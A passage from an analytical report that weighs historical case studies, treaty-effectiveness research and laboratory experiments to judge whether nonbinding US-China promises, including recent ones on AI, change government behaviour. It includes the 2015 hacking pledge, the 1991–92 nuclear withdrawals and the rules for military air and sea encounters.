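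The pledge is hard to separate from the threat of sanctions because China probably made it partly to avoid them. If so, the text worked like the terms of a settlement. Chinese officials knew from it which kind of spying would bring punishment, and Washington could quote China's promise if the theft continued.

Xi's reforms are the other main explanation. He was cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which would have included hackers who stole for private clients, and he was bringing scattered cyber units under central control. The Strategic Support Force was created too late to explain the start of the decline, but the crackdown on corruption and the central group on internet security came early enough. A more disciplined service might also carry out fewer break-ins and choose its targets better, so intrusions could fall sharply while the value of the stolen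 secrets fell much less. FireEye described the remaining threat as less voluminous but "more focused, calculated".

FireEye's numbers also have weaknesses. They come mostly from its own customers, and emptywheel (2016), a national security blog, pointed out that companies might discover break-ins months or years after they began. Late discovery would make the last few months look quieter than they were, but it is a less convincing explanation for a decline that began two years before the report came out. FireEye also had little commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. It soon cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because incidents had become smaller and quicker to clean up, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

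Thirteen groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge. At one American technology company, hackers who got in before the summit were still collecting files on navigation software in March 2016. In other cases, FireEye saw hackers install tools for future access but didn't see them take any data. A senior American official said in June 2016 that the government was not yet ready to declare that China was fully complying.

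By late 2018 the American government had decided that China was not keeping its 2015 promise, and officials said so publicly. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, with stealing from more than 45 technology companies. China denied breaking the promise.

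The charges suggest that some of the theft had never stopped. They included a campaign against companies that manage computer networks for other businesses, which prosecutors dated from about 2014. Breaking into one such company can give hackers access to dozens of its clients, so this method could do great damage while adding little to a count of intrusions. The United States did have a motive to publicize Chinese hacking in 2018, when it was using technology theft to justify tariffs. The tariffs may also have weakened China's reasons for restraint, since it was now being penalized anyway, but they can't explain thefts from before the trade war.

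The threat of punishment probably reduced the intrusions more than the pledge did. The pledge may have helped for a year or two by making clear what the United States would punish.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991–92

The United States and the Soviet Union made much larger changes after exchanging promises they had barely negotiated. On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with his own promises on 5 October. Bush announced further steps on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, responded the next day.

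Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls this form "unilateral-reciprocal" because each side acted by itself while inviting the other to follow. The two sides did almost no bargaining over terms. Bush contacted Gorbachev and the main American allies so late that, according to Koch, they could react to the plan but not consult on it in detail. By comparison, the two countries had just spent nine years negotiating START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

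The United States acted without waiting for a reply. The morning after Bush's speech, crews at all 11 bomber bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert areas, and by evening no American bomber was on alert for the first time in over 30 years (Koch, 2012). The United States finished withdrawing the tactical weapons in 1992, and its total nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

Soviet satellites could show whether bombers were parked on alert, but neither side could count the other's tactical warheads, because these are small and easy to store and the promises included no inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives estimates of the 1991 Soviet tactical arsenal ranging from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. That gap is about twice the number of tactical weapons the United States had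 deployed overseas. Without a starting figure, nobody outside Moscow could work out how much of the promise Russia had kept, and American officials have complained since the 2000s that it did not complete the reductions.

Both governments also had strong reasons to withdraw these weapons without any promise from the other. The Soviet Union was falling apart. According to Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Moscow's top concerns included control over the tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. They find that Moscow's reasons for accepting closely matched Washington's. For the United States, the weapons had lost much of their purpose as Soviet troops left Eastern Europe.

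Bush's announcement could still have made a difference in Moscow. It let Gorbachev present a withdrawal as an answer to an American concession, at a time when many of his generals already thought he had given away too much. It also let him act within days, whereas the Soviet Union might have collapsed before a treaty was concluded. The announcement plausibly affected the timing of the withdrawal, but it is much less clear that Moscow would have left the weapons where they were without it.

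Some of the American restraint was easy to reverse. Officials in later administrations insisted on keeping a significant share of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and the government didn't decide to retire them until 2010. The United States could therefore have put those weapons back on its submarines at almost any time in 19 years, but it didn't, which suggests that it had little wish to do so.

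The initiatives show that a nonbinding promise without verification can accompany very deep cuts. But the two sides were giving up weapons that had become a burden, and neither the United States nor China regards advanced AI as a burden.

### The 1998 promise not to aim missiles at each other

In Beijing on 27 June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. In *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998), Clinton said the promise would remove any prospect of an accidental launch, show mutual trust, and be a helpful signal after the recent nuclear tests by India and Pakistan.

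The first reason was wrong, or at least badly put, because removing a target from a missile doesn't prevent an accidental launch. It does make the missile less likely to land on a city. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that critics also called the promise unverifiable and largely symbolic because a crew could restore the targets within minutes.

The promise changed little or nothing on the American side, because Clinton and Yeltsin had already made the same promise to each other in January 1994. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States carried out that earlier promise by removing the targeting data from some of its missiles and setting its older Minuteman missiles to points in the ocean. A statement collected in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News* says that American forces had not been aimed at any country since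 then. By most Western accounts, China stored its warheads separately from its missiles in the 1990s, so it too had little to change.

Nobody could check any of this from outside. A missile's target setting is data inside its guidance computer, and a government that let its rival read that data would give away some of its most sensitive secrets. The earlier promise between Washington and Moscow had the same problem. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* noted that outside observers had not been allowed to confirm the new settings.

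The promise probably had more to do with politics than safety. Clinton's visit was short of results, and the South China Morning Post's *Pact 'to enhance security for both'* predicted that a deal of "little practical use" could rescue the summit's public relations. China had long insisted that any such promise come with an American commitment never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States refused, with Clinton saying his position on first use had not changed, and China accepted the weaker promise anyway.

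There is no evidence that either country broke the promise, and there could hardly be any. The 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons is similar, since it also concerns the internal workings of a nuclear command system and calls for something both governments said they were already doing.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

Promises about how ships and aircraft behave near each other are much easier to check, because both crews are present and often film the encounter. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew over, under and in front of an American patrol aircraft east of Hainan Island, coming as close as 50 feet. A similar encounter in 2001 had killed a Chinese pilot. After the 2014 encounter, officials from the two militaries held five weeklong meetings in eight weeks, according to Erickson's *When Eagle Meets Dragon*. They signed a nonbinding memorandum on safe encounters in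 November 2014, and in September 2015 they added rules for encounters between aircraft.

The rules added very little to existing obligations. The preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) cites treaties on collisions at sea and civil aviation that both countries had already joined. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* (2016) argues that customary law already required military aircraft to show due regard for each other, so the air rules created no new norms. The air rules also allowed broad exceptions. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) quotes them as saying that pilots should comply "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". An article in Lawfare asked why China would obey a nonbinding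 rule on announcing danger areas when it was ignoring a binding one with the same content.

The record since then has been uneven. US Navy records listed 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Chinese forces from 2016 to 2018, with the highest number in 2017, according to CNN's *US Navy has had 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with China*. In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole decade before. In one, an armed fighter stayed 30 feet from an American aircraft for over 15 minutes.

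The counts of 18 and 180 use different standards, so they don't show a tenfold increase. In *Sabrina Singh, Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary, Holds a Press Briefing* (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2023), Admiral John Aquilino said that only a subset of the 180 intercepts had been unsafe and unprofessional. Officials would not say how many, and the exact criteria for "risky" are classified. The comparison with the previous decade holds only if officials applied the same criteria throughout. That decade also includes years before and after the 2014 rules, so the comparison can't show whether the rules initially reduced risky intercepts.

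Most intercepts are harmless. The commander of the US Pacific air forces said that ten in one day was not uncommon (The Washington Times, 2023). An average of ten a day would mean about 7,300 in two years, of which about 2.5% were risky. The true average is presumably lower, which would make the risky share higher.

The two sides also disagree about who is to blame. In 2023 China's defence ministry released a video of what it called unsafe manoeuvres by an American destroyer, and the US Navy replied that the encounter had been safe and legal, according to The Washington Times. China objects to the American presence itself. A Chinese research group counted about 1,200 missions by large American reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2025, according to Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026). That objection helps explain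 why rules of conduct had limited appeal in Beijing, since safe intercepts would make the American flights easier to continue. The Pentagon believes that the risky intercepts were a deliberate campaign to stop the flights.

Then the risky intercepts of American aircraft fell sharply. CNN's *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off* reported that officials recorded no major incident for some time after 24 October 2023, when a Chinese fighter came within ten feet of an American bomber. A year later, the Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) confirmed the decline but said China was still making unsafe manoeuvres near the forces of American allies. In CSIS's *A Discussion on the Defense Department’s 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024), Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for the region, credited the American decision to publicize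 the intercepts, combined with "very senior level diplomacy". He had helped run both efforts, so he was not a neutral judge.

The text of the rules did not change, so something else must have made Chinese conduct much worse in 2021 and much better in late 2023. The obvious candidate is the state of the wider US-China relationship. The last serious incident came three weeks before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. As with hacking in 2015, China seems to have eased off before the summit at which the leaders announced better relations.

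The rules did give the two militaries a regular occasion to complain to each other. Michael Chase, Ratner's deputy for China, said that the annual safety talks let American officers raise specific cases of dangerous flying, and that China cancelled working-level meetings less often than meetings between senior leaders. But *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea* (Baldor, 2024) reports that China largely refused, cancelled or ignored military contacts in 2023, when risky intercepts were frequent, and that the safety talks resumed only in April 2024. The AI incident channel could fail in the same way, since tension can give one side a reason not to answer when a call is most needed.

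The talks have continued. The two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how they had carried out the rules that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

The obvious comparison is the binding agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. In the 1960s their ships had bumped each other and their aircraft had flown low over each other's decks, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after passing close to an American aircraft carrier. The agreement told commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at its ships, and to warn of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents one by one, mostly out of public view.

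American officers widely regarded it as a success, and the annual meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Still, in 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately struck two American ones in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet waters. As in the South China Sea, the rules worked least well where one side objected to the other's presence.

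Legal force may have helped, but the two cases differ in other ways that seem at least as important. The American and Soviet navies followed each other around the world, so each had crews to protect from the other's recklessness, whereas American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China. The Soviet navy also wanted the agreement as proof of its equal status, while China worries that safety rules would make American patrols look legitimate.

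### Confidence-building in the Cold War, and in AI

Lonergan expects the Cold War history of confidence-building measures to be of some use in judging the prospects for AI. She has modest hopes for such measures, and thinks the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 would neither hold back AI development nor change the balance of power.

The best-known measure of this kind is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship. His message may have kept Soviet commanders from mistaking the flights for an American intervention, though it's impossible to say whether they would have done so without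 it.

Nonbinding measures had a longer test in Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. The Soviet Union mostly gave notice but disclosed as little as it could. In 1981, during the crisis over Poland's Solidarity movement, it held an exercise with about 100,000 troops but did not state their number in its announcement, although the Act called for it.

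The Stockholm Document of 1986 was also nonbinding but much more demanding. It lowered the threshold for notification to 13,000 troops and doubled the notice period to 42 days. It also let any member demand an inspection on another's territory, which the host had no right to refuse. The following year, American inspectors visited an exercise near Minsk, a real change in conduct for the Soviet Union, which had resisted such inspections for decades.

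The Stockholm document shows that states can agree to serious verification without a treaty. The evidence that it caused Soviet openness is weaker. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, and a year after Stockholm he accepted more intrusive inspections in a binding treaty on medium-range missiles. He might have opened Soviet exercises to visitors whether or not the agreement was binding. The earlier Helsinki text may have helped, because it gave negotiators ten years of experience with notices and a list of their gaps.

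Hotlines would carry over to AI more easily than advance notices. A hotline works in much the same way whatever the emergency, provided that both sides answer. The European notice rules used troop numbers, which both alliances could define in advance and roughly check by satellite, because an army needs days to move and can't hide while moving. AI has no agreed unit comparable to troop numbers. A government could give notice of a large training run or a test of autonomous weapons, but its rival would struggle to tell whether the notice was complete.

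Lonergan sees both new difficulties and new opportunities in the technology and in the present rivalry. One encouraging sign is that China warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts, the dangers that the Cold War measures addressed, in a 2021 position paper on military AI.

### What case studies can and cannot establish

A close look at one case can show how a promise might work. Records of who called whom in 1967, or of which crews moved their bombers on the morning of 28 September 1991, show the steps between a decision and an action. The order of events can also rule out some explanations. The 2015 pledge, for example, can't have started the decline in hacking, because the decline began earlier.

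Timing is less helpful for judging the pledge's effect after September 2015, because intrusions kept falling but might have fallen just as far without it. A comparison with similar intrusions that the pledge did not cover would be better evidence. FireEye recorded break-ins in 25 countries besides the United States, most of which had no such pledge from China when the decline began. If intrusions there fell just as fast after September 2015, the pledge to the United States probably added little. However, FireEye did not publish separate monthly figures for those countries, and China made similar promises to Britain in October 2015 and to the G20 countries in November, which would soon have made the comparison less reliable.

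Risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft have become rarer since late 2023, while dangerous manoeuvres near allied forces have continued. This rough comparison suggests that the decline came from something specific to relations between Washington and Beijing rather than, say, better training of Chinese pilots. It doesn't show which part of those relations was responsible.

Studying these cases in more detail can't solve the problem of how they were chosen. Historians study the withdrawals of 1991 because they were dramatic, and the hacking pledge because a security company happened to have three years of data. Rival governments have made many vaguer promises that nobody followed up, and these could easily have had less effect than the famous ones. Other promises may have worked by preventing something from happening, which would leave very little to study.

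Governments also chose what to promise in these cases. Bush and Gorbachev made deep promises about weapons that both wanted to get rid of. Clinton and Jiang made a shallow promise about targeting, which a crew could reverse in minutes. None of these cases shows what happens when rivals make a deep nonbinding promise about something both still badly want.

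## Statistical studies of binding and nonbinding agreements

A study of hundreds of agreements depends less on the few famous ones, but it needs a list of agreements to study. Until recently nobody, including the US government, had such a list for American nonbinding agreements.

### Counting American agreements

Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built the first large collection of U.S. nonbinding agreements for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). It contains more than 800 joint statements, mostly from White House and State Department publications, and more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements, which often look like treaties, with separate articles and a termination clause. The formal agreements were much harder to find. Of 82 agencies and offices that seemed likely to make them, only 11 had substantial collections online. The researchers sent 23 freedom-of-information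 requests and sued three of the least responsive departments (State, Defense and Homeland Security).

The collection is still far from complete, and it contains no classified agreements. The Defense Department accounts for 540 of the formal agreements, more than any other agency, but when the study was finished, the department had released only several hundred of the 6,000 documents it had identified as possibly fitting the request. Some of the rest may be duplicates or internal guidance, but if even half of the 6,000 are agreements, the true number of formal agreements is roughly double the count.

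These gaps also make the trend uncertain. Binding executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year under Bill Clinton to 148 under Barack Obama, and by 2016 the nonbinding agreements in the collection were beginning to outnumber the binding ones. But agencies are less likely to have digitized their older records, so part of the apparent growth in nonbinding agreements may come from better recordkeeping. Nearly all the officials whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed said their agencies were relying more on nonbinding agreements, so their use has probably grown, though the rate is unknown.

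The collection includes only agreements with a joint text, so it leaves out promises that two governments announced in separate, coordinated statements. The 2015 US–China pledge on commercial hacking is missing for this reason, although the researchers suspect that an unpublished text lies behind it. The rule would also exclude every promise on AI that the United States and China made to each other from 2024 to 2026.

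Most of the formal agreements are modest. Promises of regulatory cooperation and of information exchange each appear in more than half of them, and promises of further meetings or consultations appear in about a quarter. Usually neither side has to make a large investment that it would lose if the other stopped cooperating. The AI dialogue of September 2026 is fairly typical by this standard.

American drafters also often seem to ignore the State Department's advice on wording. "Shall" appears in 45% of the formal agreements and in 31% of those that expressly say they are nonbinding.

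### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Counting these promises can't show whether governments keep them or change anything because of them. Researchers have studied treaties much more, and their findings provide a benchmark. If most treaties changed nothing either, making an AI agreement binding would do little to strengthen it.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarizes a review that they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and analysed 224 studies. The treaties covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

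The researchers converted each estimate into a Z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty) so that they could combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 and an effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 both give a Z-statistic of 2. The method is therefore useful for testing whether treaties have any detectable effect, but much less useful for measuring how large the effect is.

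Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If this holds for AI, turning the incident channel into a treaty without penalties might achieve very little.

However, governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to comply with, in which case treaties with penalties would look more effective even if the penalties did nothing. Trade also differs from the other subjects in ways that have little to do with how treaties are drafted. When a country raises its tariffs, it hurts identifiable exporters abroad, and their government can raise its own tariffs in return. Other countries seldom have such a direct reason to retaliate when a government mistreats its citizens.

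Treaties appeared to have larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps. If so, nonbinding agreements could also influence governments, since they involve negotiations and sometimes signatures. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign just after deciding to change their policy.

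Most surprisingly, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. The proposed explanation is that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. The convention's effect is also hard to measure because almost every country has joined, so researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with members.

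The advice that future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" goes further than the evidence. According to the summary, many treaties may lack rigorous studies, and failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there was none. The review also left out agreements between only two countries, the form most relevant to the United States and China. It found suggestive evidence that smaller negotiating forums produce more effective treaties, perhaps because they require fewer compromises. The review covered only treaties, so it can't show whether they work better than nonbinding agreements.

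### Ambitious goals without legal force

Environmental treaties provide a closer test of nonbinding promises, because some contain goals that nobody is legally required to meet. The best known is the 2015 Paris Agreement's aim of trying to limit global warming to 1.5°C. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, searched about 700 environmental agreements for goals that were precise, went well beyond existing policy and created no legal obligation. They found such goals in 80 treaties, which belong to eight groups of related treaties.

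They then looked for policy changes that a goal might have caused. They asked whether governments had set up ways to measure progress, and whether they had adopted costly policies that they probably would not have otherwise. This standard is fairly generous, since a government that made a serious effort could pass even if it missed the goal.

Governments tend to announce a goal when support for it is already growing, so a correlation alone could not show that the goal had an effect. The researchers therefore also explained how a goal with no legal force could influence governments. In their account, some governments have reasons to act but hold back because they lack some knowledge. A more eager group gets the goal into a treaty, the goal provides that knowledge, and the hesitant governments then act faster than before.

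They describe six ways this might happen. A goal could tell governments what others intend to do, condense expert knowledge into one simple target, or persuade leaders that a policy is legitimate. Other ways work through groups outside or below national governments. There is reason to doubt some of these from the start. For example, announcing a goal is easy, so it is weak evidence of what a government intends.

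Goals could have influenced policy in only two of the eight groups, those on acid rain in Europe and on the ozone layer, and only two of the six routes could explain that influence. In both groups, the goals mostly encouraged governments that were already willing, or slightly increased the number of willing governments. They had little apparent effect on reluctant governments.

Benveniste and colleagues estimated the most that these goals could have achieved. The main weakness of their estimates is the small number of cases. With only eight groups of treaties, changing the judgement on one or two would considerably change the overall result, and each judgement depends on what governments would have done without the goal.

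Most of the American and Chinese promises on AI would not have qualified for the study because they are not both ambitious and precise. "AI must be kept under human control" has no precise target, and a promise to hold a meeting by November is not ambitious. The result is still discouraging for these promises, because vaguer or less ambitious commitments seem unlikely to influence a reluctant government more than the environmental goals did.

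### How Toronto scores the G7 and G20

The longest-running attempt to check whether nonbinding promises are kept comes from University of Toronto researchers, who have published yearly scores since 1996 for the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the European Union also takes part. They later extended the method to the G20, which includes China. After each summit, they choose some of the leaders' promises and look for public evidence of what each member did. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The researchers convert these scores to 100%, 50% and 0% and average them.

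The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored 20 of the 148 promises made at the summit in Canada and found average compliance of 80%, compared with 92% and 96% for the previous two summits. Two of the 20 promises were about AI, one to keep investing in programmes that help small companies adopt it and the other to use it in energy systems and supply chains. Each scored 88%.

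Small differences between these scores mean very little. With eight members, moving one from full to partial compliance lowers the average by about six points. A score of 94% means that one member complied only partially, and 88% usually means that two did, so one analyst's opinion of one government can account for the difference.

The rules for awarding full marks are a bigger problem. At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to try to use AI to help people of all backgrounds get a fair chance at work. Under the scoring rules in the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025), a member needed at least four "strong actions" to comply fully, such as funding research on how AI will change jobs, adding AI to school lessons, retraining workers or leading an international meeting on the subject. Attending a meeting counted as a weak action. Every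 member except France got full marks, and the average score was 94%.

A large, rich government could easily do four of these things in 11 months without thinking about the summit. The actions had to fall within the scoring period, but a ministry might have planned them years earlier. The rules include no estimate of what each government would have done without the promise, so a score can measure compliance but can't show whether the promise changed what the government did.

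G7 compliance scores measure how far governments did what their leaders promised, but they don't show that the governments acted because of the promises. Political leaders and scholars sometimes treat the scores as evidence of more than they measure. In 2015 Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, cited a rate of about 80% as a measure of which objectives the G7 "actually" achieves. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% on AI, against 78% for all subjects, and concludes that what the leaders promise, "their governments then do back home". The figures support that conclusion if it is read literally, as a statement about what governments did.

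The AI average is also based on only four promises. Adding one from 2024 and two from 2025 changes it only slightly, to 91%, but seven is still a small share of the roughly 100 promises on AI that G7 leaders have made. The wider category of digital promises averages only 74% over 22 assessments, according to *G7 France*. Most of the seven AI promises are about training workers, sharing research or spreading the use of AI, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the G7 would keep a promise to delay a dangerous model.

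Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed compliance with 13 of the summit's 174 promises, none of them on AI. The average score was 70%, with China at 77% and the United States last at 27%.

China may have scored higher than the United States because it agreed with more of the promises, so the scores don't show that nonbinding promises constrain it more. The United States got full marks on only two promises, one on supply chains for energy, minerals and semiconductors and the other on fertilizer shortages. Both fit the Trump administration's interest in domestic production. The United States scored −1 on subjects the administration disliked, such as biodiversity and gender equality.

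The choice of which promises to assess may also raise the scores. The researchers prefer promises that have measurable results and that a member can at least partly keep within a year, which probably excludes some of the hardest. Many G20 promises also require little change. The G20 Research Group judged that most of the 195 promises from the 2025 Johannesburg summit were weak and largely continued what governments were already doing.

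### When signing changes nothing

Comparing countries that made a promise with countries that didn't can be misleading, because governments choose what to sign, and those that sign are usually the ones most likely to comply anyway. This is called selection, and it can produce a very large difference between the two groups even if signing has no effect.

In a hypothetical example, 100 governments can sign a pledge to require independent tests of powerful AI systems. Forty of them already plan to require these tests by law. Most of those 40 sign, along with a few governments that have no such plan but want the good publicity.

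| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Already planned to require tests | 36 | 4 |
| Had no such plan | 4 | 56 |
| Require tests later, if signing has no effect | 36 of 40 (90%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Require tests later, if signing persuades two governments | 38 of 40 (95%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |

If signing has no effect, the signatories still lead by 83 percentage points. If signing persuades two governments that had no plan, the lead grows to 88 points, but the pledge accounts for only five of them. A researcher who sees only the final laws can't tell how much of the lead the pledge produced.

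Comparing changes over time helps, but not always enough. Suppose 20 of the signatories already required tests when they signed, and the other 16 with plans passed their laws over the next two years. The share requiring tests rises from 50% to 90% among signatories and from 3% to 7% among the others, where two more countries carry out their plans. The signatories have improved by about 37 points more, even though the pledge had no effect. The comparison works only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the pledge. Several years of earlier data can make that assumption more or less believable, as the hacking figures from before 2015 did.

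Political scientists have argued about this problem. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments mostly complied after accepting a legal duty, under the International Monetary Fund's rules, not to restrict payments for trade. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the duty mainly screened governments, because those that accepted it already differed from the rest. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection was a problem but answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain, as the pledge does in the last row of the table. They also objected that von Stein's statistical correction relied on strong assumptions, and argued that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

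Researchers can reduce the problem by matching each signatory with a similar country that didn't sign. For an AI pledge, they might match on existing laws, the size of the AI industry and the party in power. But they can rarely observe what each government privately intended, which is the most important thing to match.

A close vote can provide a better comparison. If one parliament approves a treaty by two votes and another rejects it by two, the countries may be similar in most other ways. This method is of little use for nonbinding agreements because most never go to a vote.

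A change of government offers a rougher test, since the new leaders inherit promises they didn't choose. The Biden administration made the American promises at Apulia and Rio in 2024, and Trump took office in January 2025. According to the G7 Research Group, American compliance with the Apulia promises fell from 95% in the interim report to 75% in the final one, while no other member's score fell. Trump was also president for most of the period in which the United States scored 27% on the Rio promises. This suggests that the earlier high score depended more on who was in power than on the promises. But this is only one change of government, and compliance might have fallen further without the promises.

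Comparing binding with nonbinding agreements introduces another selection problem, because officials also choose the legal form. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that her agency prefers nonbinding agreements because it might lose the funding it needs to carry them out. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers tend to use nonbinding agreements with countries such as China, India and Russia, and binding ones with partners they know better. Both practices would make nonbinding agreements look less reliable even if legal form made no difference. But governments also use nonbinding agreements when both sides already want the same thing, which would make them look more reliable.

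Researchers can hold the countries constant by comparing binding and nonbinding promises within a single agreement. The Paris Agreement, for example, legally requires countries to report on their emissions but leaves their targets for cutting them nonbinding. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because a government that files its reports but misses its target may do so only because reporting is easier than cutting emissions.

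## Experiments on promises that cannot be enforced

An experimenter can randomly assign who makes a promise, who hears about a broken one, or whether breaking it carries a penalty. This avoids the selection problem, because randomly chosen groups should on average be alike in everything else, including their private intentions. But researchers cannot randomly assign governments to pledges, so they use students, voters and officials as stand-ins.

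### Pledges and grades in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) based a game on the main features of the Paris Agreement. They recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, put them in groups of five, and did not mention the climate to them.

Each player started with 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them in a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the five players. If the pool held 50 chips or fewer, all five lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of this loss by two percentage points, so it reached zero when the group put in all 100. Most players also had a separate €19, so that nobody could end up owing money.

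Above 50 chips, contributing a red chip cost a player €1 and returned €0.45 to that player: €0.05 from the pool and €0.40 from the lower chance of losing €20. Each of the other four players also gained €0.45, so the group received €2.25 in total. Each player earned €24 if everyone contributed all their chips and €14.50 if everyone kept them all. But whatever the others did, a player earned more by keeping the red chips.

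Each player first proposed a group target, and the median proposal was adopted. Each then announced a nonbinding pledge and contributed in two rounds. Everyone saw every number. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded each other from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), either after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades had no effect on anyone's money.

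In every version of the experiment, the average pledge was below the target and the average contribution was below the pledge. Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. It had the largest effect when it came at the end, where contributions were 19% higher than without grading and the average chance of disaster was 62% instead of 84%. Even that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.112), but with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

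| Chips the group contributed | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Players who gave five chips or fewer in round one (average per group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 94 | 91 | 0.09 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91 | 85 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85 | 75 | 1.66 |

The six worst groups pledged 75 chips on average and delivered 50 at most. A group usually failed if even one or two players held back in the first round, because the others saw it and gave less in the second. Small pledges predicted what players would give better than large ones did, since players who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot.

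Every group made pledges, so the game can't show whether pledging itself helped. Groups that pledged more also contributed more, but only the grading was randomized. The groups chose their own pledges, so those that pledged more may already have been more willing to contribute, the same selection problem that arises outside the laboratory.

Feld and Tyran (2005), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent*, came closer to testing the rule itself. In their game, players contributed to a common good under no rule, under a rule with a severe penalty, or under a rule whose penalty was too weak to deter anyone. The weak rule did not secure compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when the players had voted for it. Voting for the rule led them to expect cooperation from each other, and people tended to comply if they expected many others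 to. This is mildly encouraging for AI pledges, which governments choose for themselves. Some of the improvement may come from selection, however, since a group that votes for a rule may contain more people who would have cooperated without one.

In both games, people gave more when they expected others to give. This effect doesn't depend on voters, so it could influence Xi as easily as Trump. It does depend on information, and Barrett and Dannenberg's players could see every contribution. When the players had only pledges to grade, they rewarded the largest ones, and the average grade was 2.1. At the end of the game, when they knew what everyone had given, the average worsened to 3.6, and a high pledge counted against a player who had given no more than the rest. If breaches of an AI pledge stayed secret, the two governments would have only each other's pledges to judge, as the players did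 at first.

### Whether voters punish a broken promise

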